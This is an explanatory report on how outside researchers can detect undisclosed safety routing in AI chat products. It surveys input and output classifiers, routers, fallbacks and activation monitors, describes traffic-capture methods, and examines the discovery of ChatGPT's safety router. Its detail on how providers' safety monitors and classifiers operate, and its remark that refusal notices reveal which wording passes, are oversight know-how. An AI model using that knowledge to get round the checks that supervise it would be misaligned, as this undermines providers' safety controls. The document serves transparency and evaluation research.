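# Detecting undisclosed safety routing in AI products from the client side

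## What is undisclosed safety routing, and where in an AI product can it happen?

Safety routing is the practice of sending a user's request to a different AI model, or handling the request differently, because an automated system flagged it as sensitive or risky. The routing is undisclosed when the provider doesn't tell the user about it at the time. Products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run a chain of programs on the provider's servers, and several of these can change what happens to a message before an answer comes back, even though the product looks to users like a single model. Outside researchers who want to detect the routing can examine only the traffic between their device and the provider, the text of the answers, and the client, which is the web page, phone app, desktop app or command-line tool on the user's side.

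### The path of one message

Suppose a user asks a chat app how to check her company's login page for a known weakness. The client sends the server her message, a credential that identifies her account, and the name of the model she selected (the requested model). The server's response usually names a model too (the reported model), and the two names normally match.

The provider knows which account sent a message before any program reads it, so rules attached to the account can by themselves determine the outcome. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes such rules for its API, which developers' programs use to send requests directly. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to its most cyber-capable models, and requests then return the error code `cyber_policy`. If the developer gives each end user a separate identifier, the revocation can apply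 to one person; otherwise it may cover the whole organisation. The trigger, meaning the feature of a message or account that sets off the intervention, can therefore come from a colleague's requests.

Account rules can also change how a model behaves without switching the user to another model. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of that September, that it trained the model so it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. These users still talk to Astra, under the same name. OpenAI does not state there whether it tells them about the flag. A researcher testing from an unflagged account would miss the effect.

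Next the message may pass through an input classifier. A classifier is a separate model that labels a prompt or an answer, for example as related to cyberattacks. Classifiers are one kind of guardrail, a term for any filter outside the main model that can block or change a prompt or an answer. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) survey guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safety training, and sort them by whether they act before, during or after the model runs. They treat a guardrail as a function that takes the prompt, the response or the model's internal features and returns either *allow* or *block*. If it returns *block*, a stock reply such as an apology replaces the real response.

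In commercial products, the same label can lead to a refusal, a different model, a slower review or extra text in the prompt, and the provider can change which one without changing the classifier. Classifiers also often flag harmless requests. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Refusals and fallback*, warns that benign security, life-science and machine-learning work can trigger the company's classifiers, so the question about the login page could well be flagged.

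The router is the component on the provider's servers that chooses which model answers a request. It can use a classifier's label as one of its inputs. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes an example from coding tools in early 2026, when automated monitors sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. At the time, OpenAI applied these checks mostly to accounts and planned to move to checks on single requests. The difference is large for anyone trying to reproduce a switch, because an account-level switch may persist whatever the next prompt contains.

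Whichever model the router picks receives more text than the user typed. Providers normally place standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation, and they can also add text about an individual user. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short notes that a separate model writes about worrying moments in earlier conversations. ChatGPT takes them into account when a later conversation raises a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's internal tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, the work improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others, while in everyday chats users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. If those results hold, an outsider who compares ordinary conversations will find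 little, because the summaries mainly affect the rare conversations that are hardest to test responsibly.

A provider can also change the model's computation. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that the server adds to the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing text, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of parameters, which the server can switch on for selected requests, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage from the first system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that mentions both methods, along with prompt modification, as part of a design that Anthropic soon replaced. Steering vectors, PEFT and added text can all produce an invisible intervention, which changes the answer without a notice, a refusal or a change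 in the reported model name.

An output classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it or once it is complete. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes classifiers for cyber and biological misuse that evaluate output as the model generates it. In higher-risk cases, the system may pause generation while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation, and it withholds the output if the review finds a violation. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, two of the three GPT-5.6 models also have a classifier that monitors their internal activations during generation. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that users wait longer, sometimes see a notice, and sometimes never receive the content.

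Such waits are measurable in principle. Wang and colleagues define a guardrail's extra delay as

Extra delay = T(guardrail + model) − T(model),

where each T is an average response time. An outside researcher can measure only the first term, because a commercial provider does not offer the same model with its guardrails removed for comparison. A long pause is consistent with a safety review, and equally with a busy server.

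The last place routing can happen is the fallback, where a second model answers after the requested model was blocked or unavailable. In Anthropic's API, a developer can ask the server to retry a declined request on another model. The response then names the model that answered, and a marker in its content shows where the second model took over. When a classifier intervenes partway through a streamed answer, the second model continues from the text already written, but the stream's opening event has already named the requested model. A logging tool that reads only this event will credit the whole answer to the requested model.

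Anthropic also describes "sticky routing", in which the server may send later turns of a conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour after a fallback. These turns carry no handoff marker because no model declined them, but the reported model name and the usage record still show which model answered. The fallback model could therefore answer a follow-up to the login-page question even though the follow-up is harmless.

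Real products may run these steps in a different order, and several can act on one message. The client also displays only part of what the server sends, so the name of a second model can reach the user's device without appearing on screen.

### Routing for cost, load and difficulty

Providers also switch models for reasons unrelated to safety. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began using a router to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chooses based on conversation type, complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include how often users switch models and how often answers prove correct. Once a user reaches a usage limit, ChatGPT switches to smaller versions of the models.

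OpenAI's description of the router doesn't list cost or safety among the criteria. Cost is still an obvious consideration. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes the product as a network of models, some weaker and cheaper, others stronger and more expensive. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whom Goldman interviewed, gave both technical and economic reasons for routing. One economic advantage is that a provider can keep older models in service.

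The two kinds of routing soon used the same router. OpenAI (2025) wrote in October that it had been using its real-time router to direct sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models, and that it would now send them to GPT-5 Instant for users of the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model. If a message moved to a reasoning model that autumn, it may have looked difficult or distressed, and an observer cannot tell which from the switch alone. The direction of the switch doesn't settle the question either, because a safety router may pick a model that handles a subject with more care or one with less knowledge of it.

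All of this falls under the broader term model substitution, which means serving a model other than the one advertised or selected, for any reason. It is easier to show that substitution occurred than to show that safety was the motive, unless the provider gives the reason. Anthropic's API does give it. Its server-side fallback runs only when a safety classifier declines a request, and the response can record the policy category. If the requested model is overloaded or rate-limited, the API returns an error to the developer instead.

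### Four degrees of disclosure

A provider may announce a safety routing system in general terms, document it in detail, show users each intervention as it happens, or disclose nothing. Describing the system is separate from telling a user that it affected a particular message, so a provider can do either one well and the other badly.

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had first selected. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that switching happens message by message and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked. The news site The Decoder noted that the switch becomes obvious only to people who ask.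 Someone who has no reason to suspect a switch will not ask, so a company can announce its routing system publicly while individual switches stay hidden from users.

Anthropic's detailed guide gives the policy categories, the fields that record a fallback and how long sticky routing lasts. But Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model, and developers learn from the response where a declined request went.

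Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes different forms of notice in the apps and the API when a request is blocked. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, the request automatically falls back to another model, and the user is told which model handled it. In the API, the request stops by default, and the response gives the developer a structured reason. The developer decides whether to pass that information on to the person using their product.

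No provider's documentation contains an example of completely undisclosed routing, because documenting it would disclose it. Evidence would have to come from measurement, a leak or a later admission. Fable 5's original invisible safeguards don't count as an example, because Anthropic had described them publicly, although it hid each use.

### Why providers intervene and why outsiders look

There are strong protective reasons for routing. In dual-use subjects such as security and biology, the knowledge a defender needs also helps an attacker. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying weights, but Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to vetted partners and offers Fable 5 to the general public because classifiers block its use in high-risk areas. Without such an arrangement, the public would presumably get a weaker model for everything. OpenAI argues for routing people in distress to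 its reasoning models because they follow safety guidelines more consistently in its own tests. It lists re-routing to "safer models" alongside expanded access to crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks.

Neither purpose by itself requires secrecy. Anthropic bills some refused requests expressly to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, but it still returns a reason with those refusals, so at least one provider has judged that it can deter probing and give notice together. A provider might still argue against notices because they let someone probing a safeguard see immediately which wording got through.

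Outsiders have practical reasons to want notice of routing. Evaluators need to know which model they tested. Anthropic reports that where Fable 5's classifiers trigger, its scores resemble those of Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over. A tester who missed the switch would publish the older model's result under the newer one's name. To guard against this, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, records which model served each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. Customers who pay for a named model have an interest in getting it, and Goldman found that many GPT-5 users resented what they saw as a loss of control. An unidentified system may also be answering a user in crisis, and independent clinicians cannot judge whether the handoff helps her if they cannot tell when it happens.

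The prospects of finding out from the client vary with the point in the path at which the provider intervenes.

| Intervention | Trace it could leave on the client |
|---|---|
| Account-level rule | An error code or lost access to a model; different treatment of the same prompt on two accounts |
| Input classifier | A refusal with a policy category; an empty answer; a short delay |
| Router | A reported model that differs from the requested one; failing that, a change in speed or style |
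| Text added to the prompt | Often none; possibly an input count larger than the visible text explains |
| Steering vector or fine-tuned add-on | No notice and no new model name; at most a statistical shift across many answers |
| Output classifier | A pause or error partway through an answer; a notice of an extra check; missing content |
| Fallback model | A second model's name, a handoff marker or a usage record of both attempts; a longer wait for the first words |

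## How do researchers read an AI product's traffic and client software?

A researcher looking for traces of routing uses her own account and device. The browser's developer tools, an intercepting proxy and a local relay record the exchange between the client and the server. The client's debug logs record some of how the client handled that exchange, and the client's code contains field names and settings that might not appear in a single session.

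### The browser's developer tools

Desktop browsers include developer tools, which programmers use to find faults in web pages. A network panel lists the requests a page sends and the replies. In Chrome it records only while the tools are open, according to Basques and Emelianova's *Network features reference*, Google's guide to the panel, so the researcher opens it before she sends a test message. She also turns on "Preserve log", which keeps the list when the page reloads. After sending the message she selects the request that carried it. The Payload tab shows what the browser sent, normally including the requested model, and the Response tab shows what came back. A search covers headers, payloads and responses together. (Headers are the short labelled lines that accompany each request and reply.)

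This is the quickest way to find a second model name that the page received but didn't display. The panel also shows the time from the start of each request to the last byte of the reply, which is the basic data for studying delays. The same list includes telemetry, the usage data that a client sends back to its maker. The next section describes what ChatGPT's telemetry contained.

The developer tools don't cover phone apps, and they can display less than the browser received. For a WebSocket, a connection that stays open in both directions, Chrome's table shows only the last 100 messages. Mozilla's *Inspecting server-sent events* says Firefox shows streamed messages in the Response tab, but in *Server sent events not displayed in the Network panel*, a bug report that remains open, Honza describes a test page whose events appeared in Chrome but not in Firefox's panel. If a field is missing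 from one browser's panel, the researcher should check with a second tool before concluding that the server never sent it.

Screenshots of the panel are poor evidence, because Chrome lets the user edit a response header locally. A saved archive is better, usually a HAR (HTTP Archive) file, which stores the recorded requests and replies as text. Contentsquare's *How to create and send a HAR file to support* explains how to start recording, reproduce the problem and export the file. Anyone can edit a HAR file too, but other people can search it for fields that the first researcher overlooked and check whether its parts are consistent with each other.

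### Streamed responses

Chat products usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. Many do this with server-sent events, a web standard that lets a server push a series of messages to a page over one connection. Chrome's developer tools show these messages in a tab called EventStream.

Anthropic's *Streaming messages* describes the order of events in the company's API. The stream opens with a `message_start` event, which contains the message's identifier, a model name and a provisional token count, but no text. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) The answer follows in content blocks, each with a start event, a run of "delta" events that add a few characters at a time, and a stop event. A `message_delta` event near the end gives the reason the model stopped and the final token counts, and then a bare `message_stop` event closes the stream.

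The closing fields come late because the server can't report the length of an answer, or whether the model finished or hit a limit, until generation ends. In Anthropic's simplest example, the output count is 1 in the opening event and 15 in the closing one. Developers' software needs these values to track costs and to decide what to do next, such as whether to run a tool the model has called. A chat page can ignore everything but the text, since that is all a person reading the answer needs.

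Fields that arrive late in a response can also show that the input included material the user never typed. In Anthropic's example of a web search, the input count rises from 2,679 tokens in the opening event to 10,682 in the closing one, and a separate counter records one search. A researcher who saw only the larger number might suspect hidden instructions, but the search is enough to explain the increase.

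Some events produce no text. Anthropic's API marks the point where a fallback model takes over with a content block that has a start, a stop and nothing between them. A program that only joins the pieces of text will drop this marker without any error. Errors can also arrive in the middle of a stream that began normally. Anthropic warns developers that it may add new event types, which is a good reason to save the whole stream and not just the events that current software recognises.

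Pauses in the stream are also hard to interpret. Anthropic tells relay operators that during long periods of model reasoning, the connection may carry only "ping" events, which have no content. A pause in an answer may therefore mean that the model is reasoning, that a safety review is running, or that the server is busy.

### Intercepting proxies and encryption

An intercepting proxy is a program on the researcher's machine that decrypts and records traffic between the client and the server. It can record traffic from web pages, desktop apps and phone apps in a single log.

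Researchers can read this traffic on devices they control, even though practically all of it is encrypted. The encryption, called TLS, protects data in transit from outsiders such as the operator of a café's wifi. It can't hide the data from the person who controls the device, because the client has to decrypt a reply before using it.

The proxy depends on how clients verify a server's identity. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a digital document that ties the site's name to an encryption key. As Google (2023) explains for Chrome, the browser accepts the certificate because a certificate authority it already trusts has signed it. A device comes with a list of trusted authorities, and its owner can add to the list.

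mitmproxy, a widely used intercepting proxy, includes a small certificate authority of its own, which the researcher adds to her device's list. Its documentation describes what happens next:

1. The client asks the proxy for a connection to the provider's server and begins to set up encryption.
2. The proxy pauses that step, opens its own encrypted connection to the real server and reads the names on the server's certificate.
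3. The proxy makes a new certificate with the same names, signs it with the local authority and presents it to the client.
4. The client finds a valid signature from an authority on its list and sends the request.
5. The proxy decrypts the request, records it, encrypts it again and forwards it. The reply comes back the same way.

The traffic thus crosses two encrypted connections and is readable only at the proxy between them. Without the certificate authority the owner added, the client would reject the certificate at step 4 and close the connection. The *Chrome Security FAQ*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, says the browser treats an installed authority as consent to interception, because anyone able to install one could also change the browser itself.

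As long as the added certificate authority stays on the device, anyone who holds its private key could impersonate any website to that device. mitmproxy's *About Certificates* explains that the program generates a new authority on each installation, so one user's copy can't read another user's traffic. A careful researcher would still use a spare device or a separate browser profile, and remove the authority afterwards.

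She also needs to test the set-up before relying on it. mitmproxy's *Getting Started* advises loading a known encrypted page and checking that it appears in the log. Some programs ignore the device's proxy settings and connect directly, so without that check she could mistake their absence from the log for a lack of traffic.

#### Certificate pinning

Some apps use certificate pinning, which means they accept only particular certificates or certificate authorities for their own servers, even if the device trusts others. A pinned app rejects the proxy's certificate, so the connection fails and the researcher sees none of its contents.

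Pinning protects users when one of the many public certificate authorities, by mistake or under pressure, vouches for a false copy of a site. Its presence in an AI app is therefore no sign that the provider is hiding its routing. Chrome skips the pin check for authorities that the device's owner installed, so a proxy can normally record the web version of a product even when the phone app refuses the connection. The server may treat the two versions differently, however, so a researcher who has observed only the web version should record the phone app as unobserved.

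### A relay for command-line tools

Researchers can often read a command-line tool's traffic more easily, because its maker lets customers choose where the tool sends requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, has a documented setting for this, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`. The company tells users to set it together with a credential when their organisation runs a gateway, Anthropic's term for a relay between Claude Code and the model. In 2025 Anthropic listed audit logging among a gateway's uses.

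A researcher can record Claude Code's traffic with a relay, a small program on her own machine that receives each request, saves a copy and passes it on to Anthropic. She sets Claude Code's server address to the relay's address and works as usual. Because Claude Code connects to the relay as its server, she doesn't have to install a certificate authority. The relay's log holds complete requests, including the system prompt and headers, and complete replies.

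A relay's log doesn't capture everything, though. Claude Code contacts Anthropic directly to check whether its fast mode is available and whether a web address is safe to fetch, and Anthropic states that the fast-mode check never appears in a gateway's logs. Using a relay also changes how Claude Code behaves. With a custom address, it by default leaves out some headers it would send on a direct connection and turns off one way of streaming tool calls. Anthropic says these differences vary by release and advises operators not to depend on them. A researcher who finds something through a relay therefore has reason to look for the same effect on a direct connection, for example in the tool's visible output or its log.

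A badly built relay can cause faults. If it holds each reply until it is complete, Claude Code stalls. If it rewrites earlier parts of a conversation, the server may reject the next request. Even a good relay will record events that resemble routing. When a server rejects an optional feature, Claude Code can resend the request without that feature, and the log then shows two requests for one user message. A researcher could mistake the pair for a safety fallback without reading the error logged between them.

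A relay can change the model name that the client receives. ccwrap, a third-party relay for Claude Code, lets its user send requests for one Claude model to another model, and it rewrites the model field in the replies so that Claude Code receives only official Claude names. Its documentation lists this as a feature. Because any program between the provider and the client can alter the model field, a researcher has to record the reply as it arrives from the provider, before other software handles it.

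### Debug logs

Many clients can write a debug log, a file that records the program's steps so developers can trace faults. Claude Code writes one when the user starts a session with the `--debug` option. Because the client writes the log after decrypting the traffic, researchers don't need a proxy or relay to read it, and certificate pinning doesn't affect it.

A log can also show decisions that produce no traffic and so don't appear in a network capture. For example, Claude Code can request a gateway's list of models. If it finds no usable credential, it skips the request and, in a debug session, logs that it did so.

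But the log contains only what the client's developers chose to record, and they can rename or remove an entry in any release. An entry about a model switch is usually the client's copy of something the server sent, so it has the same weaknesses as the server's label. A later section covers a log from OpenAI's Codex that became important evidence.

### Static inspection of the client's code

Static inspection means reading a program's code without running it. For a web product, the researcher can save the bundles, which are the large compressed JavaScript files that the page downloads. A desktop or command-line tool comes as a binary, a file of machine instructions that may also contain ordinary JavaScript.

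Researchers can inspect client software with old, simple tools. *Reverse Engineering basics*, by gdberrio, lists programs that pull readable text out of a binary, search it for patterns and compare two versions. gdberrio used them to find a 9.88 MB JavaScript bundle inside Claude Code. Developers usually shorten variable and function names before publishing such code, which makes it hard to follow. Text that has to match something on the server survives, including header names, addresses, model names, feature flag names (for switches that the provider can set remotely) and the wording of notices. If a client can display a message about a model switch, the message is often in its code, near the name of the field that triggers it. Comparing two releases shows when the field first appeared.

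AI agents have made this work much cheaper. bem (2026), a company's engineering post, argues that the slow part was always finding an expert willing to read megabytes of compressed JavaScript. vijaychauhanseo, in *I Reverse-Engineered Claude Code. Here's What Anthropic Isn't Telling You*, estimates that repeating one such audit with an AI agent costs roughly $1 to $4.

That audit produced 24 findings, each usefully labeled with a level of confidence. Its design has two weaknesses for studying routing. First, it compared the version 2.1.85 binary with version 2.0.29 source code, so a mismatch may only mean that the code changed between versions, although a match does show that a feature persisted. Second, the live test used a fake credential and a local capture server. This setup can reveal what Claude Code sends, but no real model answered, so the test could not have detected a switch between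 models.

#### Dormant, experimental and limited code

Code in a client may do nothing for most users, because it may belong to a feature that the company has dropped, hasn't released, or has turned on for a few accounts. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic accidentally published a file that linked Claude Code's compressed program back to its original source. AkitaOnRails (2026) counted about 512,000 lines in 1,900 files in version 2.1.88. The article *Inside Claude Code* reported that the code exposed potential future features, including Kairos and autoDream. Anyone who listed the product's functions from that source would have included features its users did not have.

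A flag's name can mislead in the same way. Antigravity, a Google coding app, offers Claude models alongside Google's own. In *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, a post on Google's developer forum, Gismar reported that the browser's developer tools showed the flag `hasAnthropicModelAccess` as "false", even though Gismar had the most expensive plan and could select Claude from the menu. Gismar inferred that Google was passing the requests to another model. Google's staff denied swapping models and said that the selected model handled the main reasoning while Gemini models did background jobs.

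Their replies did not explain the flag. It could record a permission that the app no longer checks, or one that has nothing to do with the menu. Gismar's other evidence included a Gemini model's description of an internal "broker", but a model can generate false details about the system it runs in. The flag was a good reason to question Google, but it could not support the accusation alone.

### Combining code and traffic: the Claude Code analysis

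Researchers use static inspection to find out what a client could do and live capture to see what it did in one session. *How Claude Code actually works*, an analysis by minzique, uses both methods. For each release, minzique extracted about 3,000 JavaScript modules from the Claude Code binary and searched them for flags, headers, addresses and model logic. When the code was not enough to answer a question, minzique used the address setting described above to send live traffic through a relay and capture it.

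Claude Code's `anthropic-beta` request header, which lists the optional features in use, shows how the two methods fit together. According to minzique's reading of versions 2.1.80 and 2.1.81, the client builds this list for each request by checking about ten conditions. If a flag named `tengu_quiet_hollow` is on and the user hasn't asked for summaries of the model's reasoning, the client adds a value that begins with `redact-thinking`. The code doesn't show which accounts have the flag on, but a researcher can send a request and look for the value in the captured header. If it's there, the code is active for her account that day. If it isn't, the flag may be off or another condition may have failed.

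The analysis also found that Claude Code fetches account-specific settings from an Anthropic server, which returns an empty reply for most accounts. The code refers to one possible setting, which gives a particular model a context window of a million tokens, letting it take in far more text at once. Two people with the same version of the client could therefore get different behaviour under the same model name. A provider could deliver a safety setting the same way, although this one is unrelated to safety.

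Anthropic's documentation confirms another of the findings. minzique noticed that Claude Code starts the system prompt with a line of text that contains its version number and is labeled a billing header, though it isn't technically a header. Anthropic calls this line an attribution block and describes the same position and purpose. According to the documentation, Anthropic's server removes the block before the model reads the prompt, provided the block arrives first and unchanged. Because the removal happens on the server, the captured traffic alone would have suggested that the model reads the line every time.

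Other claims need more care. minzique counts 784 distinct flags in version 2.1.81, and elsewhere gives 786 events for the same version and family of names. The difference is trivial, but most of these names label telemetry events, so reading them as "784 hidden switches" would be a serious mistake. minzique also says that some model names in the binary don't match public models yet. One of them, `claude-haiku-4`, could be an unreleased model, but it could equally be a short string for recognising a whole family, because the program uses these names to check what each model can do. The analysis doesn't mark which findings came from code and which from traffic, so a reader who wants to rely on one has to test it again.

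To demonstrate safety routing, a researcher needs a reply from the server that differs from what the client requested. The flags and model names that minzique lists are not enough.

### One record, field by field

In this invented example, a researcher selects model A in a chat product, sends a question, saves the traffic and assembles the following record from it.

| Field | What it establishes alone | What it leaves open |
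|---|---|---|
| Requested model: `model-A` | The client's request named A | Whether A answered; whether the user or a default setting chose A |
| Reported model: `model-B` | The server's reply carried the label B | Whether B wrote the answer; whether B is another name for A |
| `safety_route: true` | The reply contained a field with this name and value | What the developers mean by it; whether it concerns the message, the conversation or the account |
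| Received: 2 October 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | When the recording device logged the reply, if its clock was right | Why anything happened |

Anthropic publishes an example of an ordinary exchange in which the request and the reply both contain the model name `claude-opus-5-5`. When the two names differ, the user may have requested the model by a short name that stands for a longer one. In Claude Code, for instance, `sonnet` can stand for `claude-sonnet-5-5`. Researchers therefore check the provider's list of names before concluding that the provider switched models.

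A researcher also has to know whether the browser or the server sent each field. remio's *The Perplexity Scam*, a software vendor's blog post, reports complaints that the search company Perplexity gave paying users a cheaper model than the one they had picked. It tells readers to look for a field called `display_model` in the server's response, but elsewhere it says that the name appears in the browser's request. The first would mean that the server reported a different model, and the second that the web page asked for one. The post doesn't settle which is true, and it says that Perplexity was still investigating, so the complaints remain allegations.

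The meaning of the routing flag in the invented record depends on what the software does with it, not just on its English name. If the client's code displays a notice about sensitive topics whenever `safety_route` is true, that supports the obvious reading, that the message was rerouted for safety reasons. If no code in the client refers to the field, the researcher has only the name to go on, and "true" might mean only that the message was eligible for routing. Documentation from the provider would be better evidence than either the client's code or the name.

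The timestamp lets a researcher compare the other fields with events outside the capture. She can check whether the provider reported an outage that morning or released a new version the night before, and whether the same account received replies labelled A a few minutes earlier.

From the full record, she can report that at 09:14:07 UTC on October 2, her account requested model A and received a reply labelled B, with a field named `safety_route` set to true. If B is not an alias for A, she can add that the provider itself labelled the reply as coming from a different model. She would need to compare results from other questions before saying that something in her question caused the change.

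### Keeping records that others can check

The researcher saves the raw capture first, never edits it, and works only on copies. She can also compute a cryptographic hash of the original, a short code that will come out different if anyone alters the file. The capture should include traffic in both directions and the complete event stream, because a field that looks meaningless at first may turn out to matter later.

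A researcher should note the client's exact version, because Anthropic's description of Claude Code's traffic includes many behaviours that began with a particular release. Some routing hints, for example, exist only from version 2.1.273 onwards. She should also note how she started the program. According to minzique, Claude Code identifies itself to the server differently in an interactive session and in its print mode, which returns an answer without a conversation, so a provider could in principle treat the two differently. Her notes should also say whether a proxy or relay was running and which settings she had changed.

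Many rules and switches depend on account details, so she records the subscription plan, whether the account belongs to an organisation, and any warning or verification request it has received. She also records the country she connected from, since providers can introduce features region by region, and gives times in UTC so that people elsewhere can match their own captures to hers.

Before she shares anything, she removes secrets and personal data from a copy. Login tokens and cookies are the most urgent to remove, since someone who obtains a working token may be able to use the account. It is easy to miss a token in a relay capture. Anthropic notes that the saved claude.ai login stays active if a Claude Code user sets only the relay's address and supplies no separate credential. In that case, the log may contain a live token.

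Posit's *What is a HAR file?* reports that Chromium-based browsers have left cookie and authorisation headers out of HAR files by default since version 130, which makes the files safer. Prompts, answers, email addresses and account numbers can still remain in the body or URL of a request, so researchers have to search for them themselves. Replacing each value with the same placeholder throughout, such as "account-1", hides it but still lets readers see that two requests came from the same account.

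The researcher also saves the sessions without mismatches. Without them, nobody can later work out how often mismatches occur, and ten in twelve messages is a very different result from ten in two thousand.

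## What did traffic data show about ChatGPT's safety router?

In late September 2025, ChatGPT users found the name of an undocumented model, `gpt-5-chat-safety`, in data from their own sessions. Within about a day, OpenAI confirmed that it was testing a safety router. That timing makes it possible to check which of the users' claims OpenAI confirmed.

### From the announcement to the confirmation

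Much of the dispute concerned GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it on August 7, 2025. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but brought it back after users objected. OpenAI (2026) said some paying subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to other models. People who selected GPT-4o that September had chosen it over a newer default, and they had reason to notice when its answers changed.

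In August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. On September 2, OpenAI announced a plan to send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. Its only example was conversations that show signs of acute distress. OpenAI said the change would start "soon" and did not mention notifying users. Reece (2025) welcomed the plan on his blog and regretted only that OpenAI hadn't acted earlier.

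*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) reports that the model name became public on September 27 in a thread on X. Nick Turley of OpenAI replied to the "strong reactions to 4o responses" that day or the next, depending on the time zone. He wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system and that its message-by-message switches were only temporary (Turley, 2025).

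His description was broader than the September 2 post. The system now covered "sensitive and emotional topics" and could send messages to "a reasoning model or GPT-5 designed to handle these contexts with extra care". He compared this to the existing routing of harder questions and said the aim was to keep answers in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. He didn't mention `gpt-5-chat-safety` or list any triggers. OpenAI therefore confirmed the routing, but outsiders had to infer that this label belonged to it, which is a strong inference given the timing and the word "safety".

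The Decoder reported that several users had confirmed similar results, and that a second name, `gpt-5-a-t-mini`, seemed to appear when a prompt might be asking for something illegal. The site dev.ua, relaying a BleepingComputer report, described GPT-4o conversations that switched to `gpt-5-chat-safety`.

### The Lex white paper

Lex published the most detailed account on September 28. It covers 48 interactions with ChatGPT by one tester, who had given the model a persona called Nexus. Lex picked out the interactions in which `gpt-5-chat-safety` had answered and classified the prompts by intent using DeepSeek V3.1, a language model run locally. The raw data are public.

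Lex describes the evidence as telemetry and quotes three fields from it. The field `is_autoswitcher_enabled` was true, `auto_switcher_race_winner` was `autoswitcher`, and `model_slug`, a short identifier for the model, was `gpt-5-chat-safety`. Lex concludes from these values that the switch was intentional, automated and made on OpenAI's servers.

Only `model_slug` points to safety. ChatGPT had been switching automatically between fast and slow models since August, so the other two fields could well appear in ordinary sessions. The word "race" suggests that the software chose between competing options, but Lex cites no code or documentation that defines it. The paper also doesn't give the values of these two fields for messages that stayed with the original model, so readers can't tell whether they changed along with the slug. It leaves open whether the server sent the fields to the browser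 or the browser sent them to OpenAI as usage data. In either case, the browser probably got the model's name from the server.

The tester was using GPT-5 Auto, which lets ChatGPT choose the model. This weakens Lex's complaint that OpenAI delivered a different product from the one the user had selected, because Auto users have accepted some switching, though perhaps not this kind. The complaint fits GPT-4o users better, but the evidence about them comes from other reports.

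The paper's best-known evidence is a pair of similar requests, which Lex calls a direct A/B test. ChatGPT answered the neutral request with `gpt-5` and the affectionate one with `gpt-5-chat-safety`. The table shows this pair and the two other messages the paper discusses in detail.

| Message | Expresses warmth | Contains "Nexus" | Reported model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Distil that last reply for me." | No | No | `gpt-5` |
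| "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me." | Yes | Yes | `gpt-5-chat-safety` |
| "Mmm.. It definitely is a welcome one, Nexus." | Yes | Yes | `gpt-5-chat-safety` |
| A question about how the views of "the language model" and "Nexus" differ | No | Yes | `gpt-5-chat-safety` |

None of the three rerouted messages contains a sign of distress. Lex infers that the router reacted to any emotional or persona-based language and describes it as a moderator of "para-social" relationships, which are one-sided attachments like those people form with celebrities. But all three rerouted messages contain the name Nexus, and the one that stayed with `gpt-5` doesn't. A rule that flagged messages addressed to a named persona would fit these examples as well as a rule about emotion, and so would many other rules.

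The paired requests can't separate these explanations, because the second adds both praise and the name. They also refer to different earlier replies, so the router may have assessed different conversations. OpenAI had said on September 2 that its router chose models based on the conversation's context, so something earlier in the chat could have mattered more than the final message. Each request was tried only once, so the result could also be due to chance, and a sound comparison needs repeated trials.

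The passages headed "Classifier Analysis" are interpretations of the prompts, though the heading could suggest that Lex had seen output from OpenAI's classifier. The claim that the switch made the experience worse is also untested, since the paper doesn't compare answers from the two models.

Lex's record shows only that ChatGPT reported a differently named model for some messages, including some that showed no distress. It doesn't establish the classifier's rule. It also can't show how common rerouting was, because one person talking to a persona isn't a sample of ChatGPT's users, and the paper's text doesn't give the number of the 48 interactions that ChatGPT rerouted.

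OpenAI had given "acute distress" as a reason for routing in its September 2 post, 25 days before users discovered the router. This is evidence against Lex's suggestion that the company offered that justification only after the discovery. Lex has better support for the claim that the observed routing went beyond what most readers would have expected from the post, which was almost entirely about people in trouble. However, the post gave distress only as an example, so it was vague but not clearly false.

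### What OpenAI documented in October

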